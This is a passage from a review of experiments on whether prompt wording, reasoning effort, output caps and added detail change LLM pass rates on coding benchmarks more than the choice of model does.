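The quality of a plan can explain why two responses of similar length get different results, but not why one prompt would improve GPT-4o's answers more than Llama's. Zheng and colleagues speculate that the cause is post-training, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and good responses. A model that has seen many useful restatements of problems may write a useful one when asked, while another may have learnt only what a restatement looks like. The researchers don't test this explanation directly.

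The researchers come closest to addressing this in an experiment where they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on its own successful responses. They used the CoT-retry prompts to generate 200 series of up to three attempts for each CodeContests training problem, and kept the series that ended in a correct program. They then deleted the chain-of-thought prompts but kept the model's responses to those prompts. After removing near-duplicates and problems that overlapped with TACO, they trained the model on about 160,000 series.

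The table shows results on the CodeContests test set, with up to three attempts and feedback after failures. The first score is for one submission from three programs, and the second is for 100 submissions from 300. The non-code fraction is a share of characters, not tokens.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | One submission (%) | 100 submissions (%) | Non-code fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no added prompts | 24.1 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
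| Original, with CoT-retry | 27.7 | 59.6 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned on its own responses | 29.7 | 61.1 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on the code alone | 29.1 | 60.0 | Not given |
| Fine-tuned on CodeContests solutions | 16.6 | 44.9 | Not given |

Only the second row used added prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote more text than the original without being asked, and scored higher than the original did with the prompts. Training can therefore make a model do by default what used to require a prompt, so a prompt that helps a model without this training may do little for one that has it.

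But the additional text was probably not the main reason for the higher score. Training the model on the code without the chain-of-thought responses still raised its score to 29.1%, 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to variety. After fine-tuning, the model's successive programs for a problem resembled each other less, so it more often tried something new after a failure. Training on thousands of contest problems could also have helped, whatever prompts the researchers used. On LiveCodeBench, the model's pass@1 rose only from 34.2% to 35.1%.

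The experiment makes the guess more plausible because it shows that post-training can change both how a model responds and how often it succeeds. Post-training can also make a model worse, as with the 7.5-point drop after training on the solutions supplied with CodeContests. But the experiment doesn't prove that post-training explains the differences between GPT-4o and Llama, because Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned only one model and didn't test whether this changed which prompts worked best for it. A direct test would give two copies of the same model different post-training and run the same set of prompts on both.

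Post-training can also improve reasoning while making it shorter. *ReCode* (2025) introduces a training method that rewards good reasoning. The resulting model had higher pass rates on LiveCodeBench and used fewer tokens at every difficulty level.

### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

Giving reasoning models the same prompt no longer makes their responses similar in length. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) tested five models on 1,438 olympiad mathematics problems. With a plain prompt, their average response lengths ranged from about 2,600 to 17,600 tokens. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt changed each model's average by less than 30%. Response length for these models depends mainly on which model is used and, if it has one, its effort setting, which controls how long it reasons.

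The visible part of an answer can also be a poor guide to the amount of reasoning. GPT-5 has separate settings for reasoning effort and visible text length. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) reports that more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's accuracy on this university entrance exam, while longer visible text made almost no difference. A non-code fraction that excludes hidden reasoning would therefore leave out the reasoning that raised accuracy.

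Responses of similar total length can differ greatly in accuracy. *OckBench* (Du, Kang et al., 2025) counts every token that a model generates, including its reasoning. The current version of the benchmark has 60 coding problems, drawn from LiveCodeBench and MBPP, a set of simpler exercises. The last column of this table is the average number of tokens divided by the pass rate, so it includes the tokens used in failed attempts.

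| Model and effort setting | Pass rate (%) | Average tokens | Tokens per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 96.7 | 1,739 | 1,800 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 100.0 | 4,501 | 4,500 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 93.3 | 2,338 | 2,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.0 | 2,088 | 3,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 96.7 | 32,709 | 33,800 |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.0 | 58,157 | 83,100 |

GPT-5.4 used only 12% more tokens than Gemini 3 Flash but solved 23 more of the 60 problems. GPT-5.5 at medium effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the same number, although DeepSeek's responses were almost 19 times as long. Du and colleagues chose problems on which token use varied widely between models, so the differences in length are probably larger than usual. When they applied several common ways of dividing text into tokens to the same responses, the counts differed by at most 10%, so the choice of method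 doesn't explain the differences in length.

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran four reasoning models five times each on the 164 problems of HumanEval Pro, which are function-writing tasks rather than contest problems. Three models used a median of about 2,400 to 2,500 reasoning tokens and the fourth used 3,300, but all four had average pass rates between 76.0% and 77.1%.

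One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 76.5% on this benchmark with reasoning and 71.1% with reasoning switched off. On MBPP Pro, a similar set of 374 tasks, reasoning used more than 2,200 tokens per task but raised the model's score only from 68.1% to 69.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Much of the reasoning may be unnecessary once the model has found a solution. For one HumanEval Pro problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line program. Huang and colleagues also cut the four models' stored reasoning in half and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, write programs from the first half. Pass rates on HumanEval Pro were between 3.1 points lower and 0.4 points higher than with the full reasoning. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test on 164 problems could easily miss a real loss of two or three points.

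Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve accuracy. In *FrontierCS* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking did better on open-ended algorithmic problems at medium effort than at low effort, but its score fell from 15.3 at medium to 12.6 at high. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that effort had little effect on correctness when o3-mini attempted 100 programming tasks at three effort levels. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the type of problem. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which tested older models on contest problems, reasoning models far outperformed similar models without reasoning on combinatorics and knowledge-heavy problems, but gained much less on problems that depend on spotting a key observation.

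Comparing different models can be misleading about what extra reasoning does. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks and found that those using more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates (correlation −0.70). But raising a given model's effort from low to high helped five of the ten and harmed only one. On multi-step coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found instead that models using more tokens were generally more accurate. Even so, models usually spent more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. Hard problems can make responses both longer and less accurate, so a link between long responses and failure doesn't show that length caused the failure.

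Tokens per solved problem is a useful measure of efficiency, but a model can have a low figure and still solve few problems. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests models on building game software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, using about 253,000 reasoning tokens per solved task, counting failed attempts. It solved 19 at high effort, using about 342,000 per solved task, and 18 at maximum effort, using about 494,000.

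## Tests of added reasoning requests on newer models

Many models now used for programming are reasoning models, unlike those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so asking them to reason first may be redundant or even counterproductive. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested added reasoning requests on newer models, though one also included GPT-4o. One model gained 12 points, another lost 9, and others barely changed. Some of the differences between prompts may come from the harness.

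### A plan and a proof before the code

Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, compared GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They chose 315 Codeforces problems from the CodeContests training set, with 15 at each of three difficulty levels in each of seven categories. Each model tried each problem once with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.2. One prompt allowed only code. The other required "a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof" before the code.

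| Prompt | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 46.0 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| Plan and proof first | 36.8 | 63.5 | 26.7 |
| Change in points | −9.2 | +1.3 | |

In this test, the choice of model affected the pass rate more than the prompt did, contrary to the claim that the prompt matters more. Asking for a plan and proof lowered the pass rate by 4.0 points, averaged over the two models, while switching from GPT-4o to Claude raised it by 21.4 points, averaged over the two prompts. Claude led by at least 16.2 points with either prompt, and changing the prompt moved neither model's pass rate by more than 9.2 points.

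Claude's gain is only four problems, which could easily be luck. GPT-4o's loss of 29 problems is harder to attribute to luck, but it contradicts the 8.5-point gain from chain of thought that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model at the same temperature. The experiments differ in several ways that might matter. Zheng and colleagues sent the reasoning prompt as a separate request, may have picked one that suited the model, and used the benchmark's test problems with its full tests. Jha and Jha asked for the plan, proof and program in a single response. Proving a method is also harder than restating the problem or explaining an example, and a model that can't prove its method may invent a proof.

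Jha and Jha attribute the loss to "context poisoning", in which GPT-4o writes down a wrong rule with a false proof and then writes a program that follows it. They think this happens most with greedy algorithms, which make the best-looking choice at every step and work only if those choices lead to the best overall result. The hypothesis is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. GPT-4o solved 28.9% of the greedy problems after writing a plan and proof, its lowest score in any category, but the next-lowest category, graphs, was only two problems higher. Jha and Jha also don't give its score on greedy problems with the code-only prompt, so it isn't clear that these problems account for an unusual share of the loss. A better test would have GPT-4o write programs from its own flawed plans and from correct ones, and measure how much of the loss disappears with the correct plans.

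Jha and Jha also ran each program on at most three easy public tests, which in CodeContests are the small examples from the problem statement. With the plan-and-proof prompt, only one program from either model failed for being too slow. GPT-4o solved four of the 15 hard mathematics problems with the code-only prompt and two with the plan-and-proof prompt, and Jha and Jha report that it did better with the code-only prompt by using brute force. GPT-4o may therefore have scored lower with the plan-and-proof prompt partly because it wrote fewer slow programs that only weak tests would accept.

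### How an output limit can create a prompt effect

Jha and Jha also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, which had to cover the plan, the proof and the program. Claude often wrote more than 1,000 tokens before starting the program. If a response reaches the cap partway through the code, the program stops in the middle of a line or inside an open bracket, and Python reports a syntax error. Claude's compile errors rose from 9 with the code-only prompt to 31 with the plan-and-proof prompt.

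Jha and Jha attribute this mainly to Claude formatting its answers less reliably after a long proof. They describe the cap as large enough to avoid truncation, but they also list occasional truncation of Claude's responses as a limitation. They don't report how many of the 31 errors truncation caused. This would have been easy to count because, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a response that reaches the cap is labeled as having stopped for that reason.

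If all 31 programs had passed, Claude would have solved 231 problems, or 73.3%. This is an upper bound, because some would surely have failed. If they had passed at the same rate as Claude's other programs, its score would have been 70.4%. Even that may be too high, since harder problems probably lead to longer proofs.

With the upper bound, asking for a plan and proof raises Claude's score by 11.1 points instead of 1.3, and the average effect on the two models changes from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.0. The direction of the average effect could therefore depend on 31 responses that might have passed with a higher cap. Those passes would only increase Claude's lead over GPT-4o. Truncation also can't explain GPT-4o's loss, because even if its six responses with compile errors under the plan-and-proof prompt had all passed, its score would have risen only to 38.7%.

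Reasoning models can have the same problem even with a much higher cap. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven small open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on six sets of coding tasks, including LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, and capped each response at about 32,000 tokens. For several model-benchmark pairs, more than half of the responses reached the cap while the model was still reasoning, so they contained no program.

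Adding a short instruction made responses run out of tokens more or less often, depending on the model. One instruction discouraged step-by-step reasoning and asked for brief attention to inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. It reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that ran out of tokens from 21.4% to 3.6%, averaged over the six sets, with similar accuracy. For Nvidia's OpenReasoning 7B, all four added instructions increased that share. An evaluator who recorded only pass rates couldn't tell whether such an instruction had changed the quality of the reasoning or just the chance that the model finished.

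A higher cap wouldn't fix most of these responses. Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the responses that ran out of tokens had got stuck repeating the same text. Several models did better when the harness ended their reasoning after a set number of tokens and made them answer. With the best limit, the average score of another Nvidia model, OpenCodeReasoning 7B, rose by almost 20 points. The researchers picked that limit after seeing the scores, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Even so, this harness setting changed the score by more than most prompts do.

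### Nine versions of each task for GPT-5.5

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, a much stronger reasoning model, on five tasks. Three come from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, and give partial credit up to 100 points. The other two measure how large an input a program can handle in one second. In Maximum Clique Size, the program finds the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. In Number Partitioning, it splits numbers into two groups with sums as close as possible.

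The researchers had GPT-5.5 write nine prompts for each task, in styles such as a formal specification, a checklist, a lesson for a student and a competition against other AI solvers. Two styles are close to reasoning prompts. In one, the model has to plan the algorithm before coding, and in the other it has to lay out the stages of the computation. The response may contain only code, so the model has to do this work in its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.5 then answered each prompt nine times at medium effort, for a total of 405 programs.

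The average score on the three olympiad tasks ranged from 37.2 with the lesson prompt to 47.5 with the competition prompt. The planning prompt came third with 42.3, and the prompt about stages of computation scored 37.3. The formal specification, probably the closest to a baseline prompt, scored 40.4. So asking this model to plan made no clear difference.

For each task, the table gives the lowest and highest of the nine average scores. The last column is roughly the chance of seeing differences this large if the prompts had no effect, adjusted for the five tests the researchers ran. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

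| Task | Lowest average | Highest average | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner Challenge (olympiad, 2022) | 57.7 | 79.4 | 0.048 |
| Message (olympiad, 2024) | 29.0 | 36.3 | 0.086 |
| Migrations (olympiad, 2025) | 18.7 | 34.2 | 1.000 |
| Maximum Clique Size | 56.7 | 72.3 | 1.000 |
| Number Partitioning | 78.7 | 87.5 | 0.039 |

With only nine runs per prompt, a wide range of averages is weak evidence that the prompt affects results. The averages for Migrations differ by more than 15 points, but most prompts had almost the same median, and a few unusually good runs produced much of the difference. On Maximum Clique Size, every prompt led to at least one program that couldn't handle networks of more than 87 nodes and at least one that could handle 183 or more. Run-to-run variation was much larger than any difference between prompts.

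One of the two significant results, the one for Number Partitioning, may come from the test harness. Alarifi and Alam timed the programs on a fanless laptop, in the same prompt order each time. Scores fell as the timing went on, probably in part because the laptop slowed down as it heated up. The two prompts that asked for planning came last, and none of their programs got beyond 43 numbers, while five of the nine programs from the first prompt reached 45. The researchers therefore treat this result as tentative. Running the programs in random order would have avoided the problem.

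On the remaining task, Prisoner Challenge, the p-value was only just below 0.05. The competition prompt had a median score of 80, and the other eight prompts each had a median of 65. The advantage may not come from the idea of competing, because each style had only one prompt per task and the prompts differed in length and content. For Maximum Clique Size, for example, two of the nine prompts mentioned that the networks were random.

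The experiment tested only GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether the prompt matters more than the model. The 10-point range between prompts might be larger or smaller than the gap between GPT-5.5 and another model on these tasks.

### Two results for o4-mini

Two experiments with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, found very different prompt effects. *Analyzing Prompt Engineering for Code Generation Accuracy with o4-Mini on CodeForces Problems* (Padiyar, Kurchania and colleagues, 2025) used 90 fairly hard problems published after the model's knowledge cutoff and submitted the generated programs to the official Codeforces judge. It therefore avoids the weak tests and old problems used in Jha and Jha's experiment.

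| Prompt | Problems solved out of 90 | Pass rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added prompt | 40 | 44.4 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 38 | 42.2 |
| Prompt chaining | 50 | 55.6 |
| Advanced chain of thought | 51 | 56.7 |

A plain request for chain of thought made almost no difference. The model solved ten more problems with prompt chaining, which splits the work into a series of requests, than with no added prompt, and eleven more with the more structured "advanced" prompt. Padiyar and colleagues compared the prompts using McNemar's test, which considers only the problems that the model solved with one prompt but not the other. Because they made several comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0166. The advanced prompt met this threshold (0.0139) and prompt chaining didn't (0.0249), but their results differ by only one problem, so there is little reason to accept one and dismiss the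 other.

These results are good evidence that how a prompt structures the reasoning can matter even for a reasoning model. However, they come from only 90 problems and, again, a single model. Prompt chaining also changes more than the wording, because it gives the model several turns to work on the problem.

Some larger gains that researchers attribute to prompting have even less to do with wording. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, raised the number of problems DeepSeek-R1 solved from 5 to 46 out of 80 by telling the model about errors in its programs, letting it try again, and adding information about the problems it still couldn't solve.

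The other experiment with o4-mini, in *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025), also tested Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 50 problems from contests run by Codility, a company that makes programming tests. Each of the four prompts contained one sentence about what to aim for: an effective solution, passing all the tests, running efficiently, or both of the last two. None of them asked for reasoning. Each model wrote 64 programs per problem, or 16 per prompt if divided evenly. The table gives the average percentage of correctness tests that a program passed. This is more lenient than a pass rate, because a program that fails one test out of ten still scores 90%.

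| Prompt | o4-mini (high effort) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 96.0 | 93.6 | 72.1 |
| Correctness | 95.6 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| Efficiency | 96.1 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| Both | 94.7 | 92.8 | 72.6 |

The best and worst prompts differ by less than one point when averaged over the models, while the best and worst models differ by more than 23 points when averaged over the prompts. The models rank in the same order for every prompt. However, Gemini and o4-mini differ by only about two points, so a prompt that helped just one of them could plausibly reverse their order.

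The prompts had a slightly larger effect on speed. Meaden and colleagues ran separate tests with large inputs, and Claude passed 33.8% of them with the neutral prompt and 37.2% with the prompt asking for efficient code. That increase was small compared with the gap between the two models, since o4-mini passed over 92% with every prompt.

The two experiments don't contradict each other. Padiyar and colleagues' more elaborate prompts changed how the model worked through a problem, and without them it failed more than half of the problems. The COMPASS prompts only specified a priority, and o4-mini was already passing almost every test.

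### Scores near 100%

A model that scores 96% can't gain more than four points from a better prompt. On half of the problems in COMPASS, all 64 of o4-mini's programs passed every correctness test, so the choice among these prompts made no difference there. Likewise, if every model scores above 95%, switching models can't change the score by more than five points.

It is hard to tell from these results whether stronger models are less sensitive to prompts. Meaden and colleagues describe o4-mini and Gemini as robust to phrasing, and suggest that weaker models may benefit more from explicit guidance. Claude's scores did vary slightly more across prompts, with a range of 2.3 percentage points compared with 1.4 for o4-mini. But o4-mini had much less room to improve. Its share of failed tests rose from 3.9% with its best prompt to 5.3% with its worst, an increase of more than a third, while Claude's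 rose from 26.8% to 29.1%, an increase of less than a tenth. By this measure, o4-mini is more sensitive. Chance could account for most of these differences, so neither comparison supports a firm conclusion.

In COMPASS, Claude gained only about one point in correctness from the prompt that emphasised passing the tests, even though it had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain its small gain. A sentence about priorities probably has little effect when the problem statement already makes clear that the program has to work.

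Newer models score even closer to the maximum on some contest-style benchmarks. GPT-5.5 at medium effort missed only two of Du and colleagues' 60 coding problems, so a better prompt could help it solve at most two more. At the same effort, it averaged only 25 points out of 100 on the Migrations task, so harder tasks still leave room for both prompts and models to affect scores.

If a model already scores 96% on a benchmark, a better prompt can add at most four points, but a prompt that leads the model to leave out the code block, or to run out of tokens before writing the program, could lower the score by almost any amount. Large prompt effects on benchmarks with scores near the top would therefore mostly be harmful.

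### Do prompts matter less for reasoning models?

Asking a model to think step by step probably makes little difference if it already works through problems on its own, and the request had little effect on o4-mini. But Twist and colleagues found that prompts can still do a lot of harm by making a model reason less. Qwen3-32B lost 17 to 19 points when they told it to keep its reasoning brief or to consider only the main aspects of the problem. The model had rarely run out of tokens, so it had little to gain from shorter reasoning. Switching its reasoning off entirely lowered its score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, which suggests that the prompts did harm by cutting useful reasoning short. Telling it to use no more than 8,000 tokens had much less effect on its accuracy.

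Prompting techniques don't necessarily help newer models less. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five techniques on 218 Python functions, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. None of the six is a reasoning model. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes lowered GPT-4o's score. But worked examples substantially helped both Qwen2 7B and the newer Qwen2.5 7B. The results for the two Mistral models were mixed, and the newer one is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size.

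Training for a narrow task can make a model worse at handling added requests. *VeriInteresting* (2026) studied models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Commercial models were less sensitive to the prompt than small models specialised for code, which gained the most from a structured output format. Two models fine-tuned on Verilog problems did well with simple prompts and much worse when they also had to follow a structure or write out their reasoning. This fits the idea that post-training affects which prompts work.

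Developers now mostly advise against asking reasoning models to think step by step. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3, o4-mini and similar models, recommends short, direct prompts and warns that the instruction "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hinder these models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide recommends describing the desired result and leaving out step-by-step directions unless the exact steps matter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the amount of reasoning as a setting, and its prompting advice covers other things, such as when the model should ask questions and how much it should test its code.

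Padiyar and colleagues' results only partly support this advice. The plain request for chain of thought didn't help, but o4-mini did best with prompts that were more elaborate than OpenAI recommends. A developer's general advice covers many kinds of work, so it may not identify the best prompt for contest problems. OpenAI also doesn't give test results for its advice in these guides, so the advice is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

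Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system message from its programming tool, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Most of the old instructions were apparently unnecessary for these models, though the remaining ones may still matter a great deal. Anthropic's result also doesn't show what happens when a reasoning prompt is added to a bare problem, because it comes from removing instructions.

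Anthropic generally advises users to control the amount of reasoning mainly through the effort setting. Users can't switch reasoning off in several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The output cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so Anthropic tells users to set it high enough for both. It also publishes separate prompting guides for different models and advises testing a technique measured on one model before using it with another.

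## Experiments that change the tone, technique or detail of a request

A polite request and a rude one can describe the same task. If a model's pass rate differs between them by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Deleting a fact from the problem statement also changes the information the model receives. Without the 200,000-character limit in the Backspace problem, for example, the statement gives less reason to avoid a slow program that tries every possibility. If the model's pass rate fell, that would show the value of the missing fact rather than a sensitivity to phrasing.

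An experiment can isolate the effect of wording only if its changes to the prompt leave the task intact, as a new tone or a few typing errors do. Changes that alter the task also count as changing the prompt, so a large effect from either kind can seem to support the claim that the prompt matters more than the model.

### Flattery, favours and threats

In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed only the sentences in front of each problem. They based these sentences on a list that psychologists use to classify how people try to influence each other at work.

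| Framing | What the added sentences do |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Ask for a solution in one plain sentence |
| Rational persuasion | Explain why a program that passes the tests is useful |
| Exchange | Offer credit and promise to use the answer as the reference solution |
| Inspirational appeal | Describe the task as a chance to inspire new programmers |
| Ingratiation | Praise the model's skill and past work |
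| Personal appeal | Ask for a favour as a friend |
| Legitimating | Cite official policy and a formal agreement |
| Pressure | Threaten bad consequences and say that the user will watch the model work |
| Pressure, alternative version | Make the same threat but say that the user will review the finished work |

The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched off, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. The models attempted 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 485 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which involve fixing real bugs in open-source projects. Each model answered every prompt three times, except the reasoning model, which answered once. This produced about 180,000 responses, but the researchers used only the first run in their statistical tests.

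On LiveCodeBench, both pressure versions produced fewer correct programs than the neutral request (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03). None of the other six framings differed significantly from neutral. The two pressure versions are so similar that they count as little more than one test of threatening language.

Deaconu and colleagues report the loss as an effect size, not as a change in pass rate. The largest difference was a quarter of a standard deviation. A pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so if they calculated the effect size in the usual way, pressure lowered the pass rate by at most 12.5 points. The true loss could be much smaller, because their statistical model accounts for some problems being harder than others. By another measure, framing explained about 1.5% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors.

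Correctness differed more between models than between framings, and Qwen3 and Llama 4 did best. Deaconu and colleagues conclude that model choice mattered far more than framing on nearly every measure. The effect of framing on correctness also depended on the combination of model and problem difficulty, so the average loss under pressure may not apply to a particular model. The researchers don't say which combinations lost most.

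On SWE-bench Verified, framing had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45), while the choice of model explained about 11% of the remaining variation. A small effect of pressure would have been hard to detect there. Averaged over all the study's measures, results on this benchmark changed by about 27% from one run to the next, compared with 1.2% on LiveCodeBench.

The researchers suggest that threatening language tends to appear with short, hurried answers in models' training text. A model could reproduce this pattern without understanding the threat. In one LiveCodeBench problem, a program has to split a string into dictionary words with as few letters left over as possible. After the neutral request, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a program that tracks the smallest number of leftover letters at each position. After the pressure prompt, its program tracked only whether dictionary words exactly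 cover the string up to each position, so it fails if a leftover letter comes before another word. The second program also had fewer comments. This is only one pair of responses, so the difference may be due to chance.

The framings change more than tone. The pressure prompts demand work of the highest standard, and the inspirational one mentions a concise, elegant solution, so they partly work as instruction prompts. All eight framings are also longer than the neutral request. Before running their tests, Deaconu and colleagues dropped 2,038 LiveCodeBench responses that weren't Python code. If some framings led to more of these responses than others, the comparison would miss part of the framings' effect.

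### Are accurate models less sensitive to phrasing?

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that solve more problems are also less affected by phrasing in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. They had another model, DeepSeek-Chat, rewrite each description as programmers with different moods and personalities might phrase it, such as an anxious beginner or a confident senior engineer. Each problem had 90 versions, 30 each with light, moderate and heavy rewriting. They tested 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, generating 16 programs per prompt.

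The PromptSE method compares a model's score on each original problem with its score on every rewritten version. The score is the share of programs that pass, giving more weight to programs the model assigned a higher probability. A smaller average difference means the model is more stable.

Ma and colleagues describe their stability scale as running from 0 to 1, but the weights in their formula add up to only two-thirds, so a perfectly stable model would get 0.667. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the highest pass@1, 82.0%, and a stability of 0.403, which means its score on a problem changed by about 40 points on average when the phrasing changed. Python-Code 13B had a pass@1 of 28.4% and a stability of 0.606, an average change of about 9 points. The most stable model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.646, an average change of 3 points.

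These examples suggest that accurate models are less stable, but the overall correlation of −0.43 was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are largely separate, but their data can't establish that. The 95% confidence interval, −0.88 to 0.25, is consistent with a strong negative relationship as well as with none.

A weak model can also seem stable just because it fails most problems however they are worded. If it solves 3% of problems with the original wording, its pass rate can't fall by more than 3 points on average. A high stability score is therefore a poor reason to choose a model without also checking its pass rate.

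Heavy rewriting changed pass rates about as much as light rewriting. The average absolute change was 7.8 points for light rewriting, 8.2 for moderate and 7.8 for heavy. Any rewording may be enough to change an answer, or much of the change may be run-to-run variation. Giving the models the original prompt a second time would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Ma and colleagues report no such comparison.

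### Five techniques and three similar models

Many lists of prompting techniques mix changes of wording with extra information. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) tested five techniques on 221 functions from open-source Python projects. It used all 32 combinations of including or leaving out each technique, which gave 7,072 prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) each answered every prompt three times.

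| Technique | What it adds to the prompt | Effect on pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | The function's name and parameters | Significant gain for all three models |
| Examples | Two inputs with their correct outputs | Significant gain for GPT-4o and Llama 3, not for Mistral |
| Chain of thought | A request to think step by step | Not significant |
| Persona | The role of a developer who writes clean, simple code | Not significant |
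| Packages | A list of available software libraries | Not significant |

The two techniques that helped both supply facts about the task. The examples, which Khojah and colleagues call "few-shot", contain no code and resemble the sample inputs and outputs in a programming contest problem. The persona and the chain-of-thought request specify how the model should work but add no detail about what the function should do.

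One task shows why the signature and examples help. Its description is only to convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format. The signature, `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, shows that the function also takes an optional time zone, and the examples show how to print it. Without the signature, a model might write a function that takes one argument, which would crash when a test supplied two. When prompts included the signature, GPT-4o's and Llama 3's programs crashed less often for such reasons, and a larger share of the failures were wrong answers from programs that ran.

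Supplying both the signature and the examples brought little extra benefit, probably because they contain much of the same information. The value of the examples may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers first removed any examples from the original descriptions, so some of the gain could come from restoring them.

Averaged over all 32 combinations, GPT-4o solved 52.2% of the tasks, Llama 3 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%, a gap of 5.3 points between best and worst. GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 47.1% with chain of thought alone to 57.5% with the signature and examples. This 10.4-point range is almost twice the gap between the models, so the prompt mattered more than the model when measured by range. With its worst prompt, GPT-4o did about as well as Mistral on average.

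But the best and worst prompts differ in three of the five techniques, so this comparison doesn't show that any one technique has an effect of more than 5.3 points. Khojah and colleagues plot the individual effects but don't give the numbers. The signature seems to have the largest effect, but it isn't clear whether that effect is larger than the gap between the models.

The result also depends on which models the researchers compared. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, two models from the previous generation, on the same prompts and found lower pass rates, but left both out of the main comparison for brevity. Including them would have widened the gap between models without changing GPT-4o's 10.4-point range.

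A small change in wording can also change the information in a prompt. Khojah and colleagues originally introduced the list of packages by saying that the function "uses" them. This was sometimes false, because the list covered the whole file, and it led models to use the wrong packages. The researchers reduced the problem by saying that the function had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them. Because this edit corrected a false statement, it doesn't show that the models were sensitive to phrasing.

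### From a bare signature to step-by-step instructions

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) measured how pass rates change as a prompt becomes more detailed. Their method, PartialOrderEval, starts with the most detailed prompt for each problem and makes shorter ones from it. GPT-4.1 wrote the detailed prompts from the original description and a correct solution. Another model summarised them in 10 to 200 words, and the researchers made further versions by removing paragraphs or sentences. The shortest prompt contains only the function's signature and any code that must come before it. Each problem has 41 prompts in total.

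The researchers tested eight Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama models on HumanEval and on two sets of 60 scientific computing problems in C++ from the ParEval benchmark. In the OpenMP set, the program has to divide its work between several processor cores. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, with one program generated per prompt.

| Prompt | HumanEval (%) | ParEval, OpenMP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
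| No description | 28.0 | 48.3 |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6 | 66.7 |
| 200-word summary | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Most detailed prompt | 86.0 | 96.7 |

These effects are far larger than any in the wording experiments. On OpenMP problems, replacing the original prompt with the most detailed one raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate by 30 points. With the original prompts, that model led the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen by 36.7 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 13.4. Its gain from added detail was therefore larger than its lead over the much larger Llama.

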